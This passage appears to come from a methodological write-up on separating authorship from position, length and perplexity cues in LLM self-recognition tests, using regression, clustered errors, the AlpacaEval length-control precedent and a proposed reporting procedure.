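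Matching on perplexity changes the mix of texts. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of news and forum pairs, a model picks its own text 75% of the time on news and 55% on forum posts, for reasons unrelated to perplexity. If matching keeps 5% of the news pairs and 40% of the forum pairs, the overall score falls from 65% to 57%. This drop would look like an effect of perplexity, but it comes entirely from the larger share of forum pairs.

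Length also affects position bias, which Davidson and colleagues found to be stronger on longer pairs. Suppose a model's log-odds favour its own text by 0.2 because of authorship and by a further 0.41 because that text is longer. Cutting the texts to equal length removes the length cue and also reduces the position bias from 3 to 1 in log-odds. Averaged over both orders, the probability of choosing the self text then rises from 52.9% to 53.9%, because the weaker position bias masks less of the remaining preference. An experimenter who compared only these two scores would wrongly conclude that length had no effect.

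### One equation for all three cues

*Logistic regression* estimates how several features jointly affect a yes-or-no outcome. In this case the outcome is whether the model chose the first text:

log-odds(first text) = position + authorship × A + length × log(length ratio) + perplexity × log(perplexity ratio)

A is +1 if the self text comes first and −1 if it comes second. Both ratios divide the first text's value by the second's. The four coefficients have these meanings:

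- The position coefficient, or intercept, is the position bias *b* from earlier. At 0.8, the model would choose the first of two otherwise equal texts 69% of the time.
- The authorship coefficient corresponds to *d*, but now describes the preference for the self text when length and perplexity are equal. It still includes every cue the equation leaves out, such as quality.
- The length coefficient shows how strongly the model favours longer text. At 1.0, making a text 1.5 times as long multiplies the odds of choosing it by 1.5. At 2.0, it multiplies them by 2.25.
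- The perplexity coefficient is negative if the model favours predictable text. At −0.5, halving a text's perplexity multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 1.4.

The length coefficient reflects any preference for information as well as the effect of word count, because longer texts usually contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into a part unrelated to length and an "information mass" that depends on length.

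An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can average the log-odds for the self text over both orders, which removes the position term and leaves an ordinary linear regression:

average log-odds(self text) = authorship + length × log(self length / other length) + perplexity × log(self perplexity / other perplexity)

The authorship coefficient is then the height of the fitted line where both ratios are 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

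### An example with order and length

In an invented example that leaves out perplexity, a model has a position coefficient of 0.8, an authorship coefficient of 0.2 and a length coefficient of 1.0. Its own text is 1.5 times as long as the other text, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405.

When the self text comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.405 = 1.405, a probability of 80.3%. When it comes second, the log-odds of choosing the first text are 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.405 = 0.195, so the model picks the first text 54.9% of the time and its own 45.1%. Averaged over both orders, the model picks its own text 62.7% of the time.

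To predict the score at equal length, the experimenter keeps the coefficients and sets the length term to zero. The log-odds of choosing the first text become 1.0 when the self text comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, and the average probability of choosing the self text falls to 54.3%. Setting the position coefficient to zero as well leaves only the authorship coefficient of 0.2, which gives a probability of 55.0%.

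| | With position bias | Without position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Self text 1.5 times as long | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Equal length | 54.3% | 55.0% |

Most of the raw score's 12.7-point lead over chance comes from length. But a paper should not assign a fixed number of points to each cue, because in the table, removing position bias adds 2.0 points when the self text is longer and only 0.7 when the lengths are equal. The coefficients don't depend on the order in which the experimenter removes the cues, so they are better for comparing models.

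### When to add interactions

The basic equation assumes that each coefficient is the same for every pair. An *interaction* lets a coefficient change with another variable, and earlier results suggest four that may matter:

- Position with combined length, because position bias can grow as the two texts get longer.
- Authorship with combined length, because a model may find its style easier to detect in longer texts.
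- Authorship with the source of the other text, because telling oneself from a human is a different task from telling oneself from another chat model.
- Length with the dataset, because Ackerman and Panickssery found a much stronger link between length and choice on DOLLY than on SAD.

Combined length should enter the regression as its difference from the average, so that the main coefficients describe a pair of average length. Each interaction makes the estimates less precise, so with a few hundred pairs it is better to choose one or two interactions before looking at the results than to try them all and keep the ones that look interesting.

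### Why errors should be clustered

Suppose a test uses 1,000 articles, with six rival summaries for each and both orders of every pair. The dataset has 12,000 rows but far fewer independent observations, because the model's own summary of an article appears in all twelve of that article's rows. If that summary is unusually recognisable, it affects all twelve.

Ordinary regression software ignores this and reports standard errors that are too small. If the evidence about authorship has a correlation of 0.3 between rows from the same article, the correct standard error is √(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 2.1, times the reported one. *Clustering* the errors by source text corrects this by treating each article as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

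Repeatedly resampling whole articles and refitting the regression has the same purpose. In their work on graders, Pombal and colleagues similarly drew 1,000 resamples of whole benchmark items for their item-level measures. They used the same resamples for both quantities when comparing two related ones, which would also suit estimating the difference between a raw and an adjusted score.

Shared rivals can create dependence too. St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against a rival of equal Elo, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals are too narrow because they don't account for rivals shared between judges. Clustering by rival works poorly with only six rivals. In that case, researchers can report a separate result for each rival and avoid claims about rivals they did not test.

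### Where the regression breaks

The adjusted score is a prediction for pairs with equal length and equal perplexity. It lies within the observed data if there are plenty of such pairs, along with others that differ in each direction; otherwise, the regression has to extrapolate.

SAD is the extreme case. The self text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, with a typical ratio of 0.11. Suppose a model picks its own text 75% of the time in a typical pair. Very different coefficients would produce that result:

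| Authorship | Perplexity | Picks self text at a ratio of 0.11 | Picks self text at equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| −1.1 | −1.0 | 75% | 25% |

The regression can still distinguish between the rows, because the ratio varies from pair to pair. If the model favours its own text more at a ratio of 0.05 than at 0.25, the fitted perplexity coefficient will be negative. But the regression then extends this slope to a ratio of 1, where there are almost no pairs to check it against.

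This makes the estimate moderately less precise. With one cue in the linear version, the standard error of the authorship coefficient grows by a factor of √(1 + (m/s)²), where m is the average log ratio and s is its standard deviation. If the log ratios are normally distributed, the factor is about 2.5 on SAD and almost exactly 1 on XSUM, where the self text had lower perplexity in 54% of pairs. A large enough dataset could offset the loss of precision.

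Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can bias the result, and more data would not fix this. Suppose a model has no self-recognition, and its preference for predictable text follows 1.1 × tanh(log ratio), an S-shaped curve that levels off when the difference is large. A straight-line fit to pairs distributed like SAD's would then predict a score of about 66% at equal perplexity, when the true value is 50%. On pairs distributed like XSUM's, the same mistake would cause almost no error. The SAD result could still have a narrow confidence interval, because the interval measures sampling error and is calculated on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

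Experimenters therefore need to report the share of pairs in which each cue favours the other text. If that share is as low as 1%, they should generate new texts or leave out the adjusted score.

### The precedent from AlpacaEval

The most developed version of this method comes from research on graders. To estimate a model's win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the AlpacaEval grader's preferences with three terms:

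log-odds(model beats baseline) = model + length × tanh(scaled length difference) + instruction

The model term represents the difference between the two models that length doesn't explain. The length term uses the same S-shaped curve as above, on the assumption that extra length matters less and less as the gap grows. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some of the 805 tasks than others, which makes the estimates more precise. After fitting the equation, they set the length term to zero, predicted the probability of a win on each instruction, and averaged the predictions.

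The adjustment made the scores harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate, which had differed by more than 40 points between concise and detailed answers, now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase was measured across 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

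Adjusted win rates remain somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length limit given to one model and found that its adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A limit can change the quality of an answer as well as its length, so part of that variation may reflect real differences in quality.

Adjusting for length can also be unreliable when the answers overlap too little in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes a fine-tuned model whose answers averaged 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it started from. Its adjusted win rate looked too high compared with its results on another benchmark, and the paper suggests that a lack of shorter answers may have made the estimate unreliable.

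The method needs two changes for self-recognition. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and left position out of the equation, but a self-recognition test needs the intercept.

The other change is to leave the length and perplexity coefficients without *regularisation*, a penalty that pulls a coefficient towards zero. Dubois and colleagues penalised the length coefficient to stop developers from cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. This trick raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and the penalty brought it down to 12.2%. When length and the model's identity could both explain a result, the penalty makes the regression attribute more of it to identity. In a self-recognition test, the regression would then attribute some effects to authorship that could be due to length, so leaving out the penalty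 is safer.

### A regression that removed an apparent self-preference

A more recent regression shows how much such a result can depend on which models are included. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied self-preference without using text the models had written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Writing style could not affect the ratings, but a simple classifier still identified the model behind 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

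Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average rating than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a *mixed-effects regression*, which accounts for harsh and lenient judges, strong and weak selectors, and repeated ratings of the same selection. The regression also included a coefficient for the extra points judges gave their own selections.

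With all ten judges, the coefficient was 0.181 and statistically significant, so the controls alone did not remove the self-preference. Excluding Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores in every category, reduced it to 0.003. A judge like this can show self-preference in the regression without favouring itself, because if its own selections are weak, it rates them much like everything else while other judges mark them down.

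Excluding judges after seeing their ratings is questionable, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, letting the self-preference effect vary between judges. The estimate stayed at 0.181, but its 95% confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The first estimate had looked precise because it used 9,000 rating runs, but these came from only ten judges. The wider interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable average self-preference across judges. This doesn't show that the effect is zero, and individual judges differed widely.

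The second experiment attached labels to selections that a judge had rated almost equally. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points compared with attributing it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it, and the true source had no significant effect. A belief about authorship can therefore change a rating even when the judge shows no sign of recognising its own work. The study provides a precedent for the statistical analysis, but it does not measure self-recognition because the judges never had to say who had made a selection.

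In a self-recognition test, the equation should be fitted separately for each model, as Dubois and colleagues did for most of their coefficients, so that a model that always picks the first text can't affect another model's result.

### A combined procedure

The steps below are ordered to limit interference between the corrections. Published self-recognition tests have used most of the early steps. The joint regression is a proposal adapted from AlpacaEval.

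1. **Generate the texts.** Give the model the same instructions as the other authors, and save the full prompt for calculating perplexity later. Ackerman and Panickssery kept their prompts as close as possible to the ones the human writers had received. Generating extra texts at several lengths, so that either text can be the longer one, is a proposal based on the advice about overlap in AlpacaEval.

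2. **Strip giveaway phrases.** Remove stock openings, model names and formatting that only one source uses. Arjun Panickssery, Davidson and their colleagues all took steps of this kind. This step comes before any measurement because it changes both length and perplexity.

3. **Equalise length.** Cut both texts in each pair to the same length, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, and recalculate perplexity afterwards. Keeping the uncut pairs as a second test set is a proposal. The regression needs them, because it can't estimate a length coefficient from texts of equal length. The uncut pairs also provide a check, since the score the regression predicts at equal length should be close to the score on the cut texts. A large gap would suggest that the cut destroyed useful evidence or that the regression has the wrong shape.

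4. **Show both orders.** Run every pair twice with the texts swapped, and save the probabilities if they are available. This is standard practice in the paired tests by Arjun Panickssery, Davidson, Ackerman, St. Amand and their colleagues.

5. **Compute the cue-only baselines.** Calculate how often the longer, shorter, more predictable and less predictable text is the model's own, for both the cut and the uncut pairs. Ackerman and Panickssery published the percentages needed for this and compared the model with a perplexity rule. Reporting every rule as a score beside the model's accuracy is a proposal.

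6. **Fit the regression.** Fit it first with position and authorship, then add length, then perplexity, and cluster the errors by source text. Ackerman and Panickssery ran a logistic regression with length ratio as the only predictor, and St. Amand and colleagues used a linear one to estimate accuracy at equal Elo. Combining position, length and perplexity in one equation is the proposal. Adding the terms one at a time also lets readers who regard perplexity as part of self-knowledge use the result without that correction.

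7. **Report raw and adjusted scores side by side.** Ackerman and Panickssery showed accuracy before and after equalising length. Work on graders offers a precedent for doing this with a regression: *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, defines both a raw and a length-controlled win rate for its AlpacaEval results. Extending this to perplexity is a proposal.

For each model and each source of other text, the final report should contain:

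- the raw score in each order and averaged over both
- the score on the cut texts
- the predicted score at equal length, and at equal length and perplexity
- all four coefficients, with confidence intervals clustered by source text
- the cue-only baselines
- the share of pairs in which each cue favours the other text
- the number of pairs lost at each step, and the results with and without any excluded models
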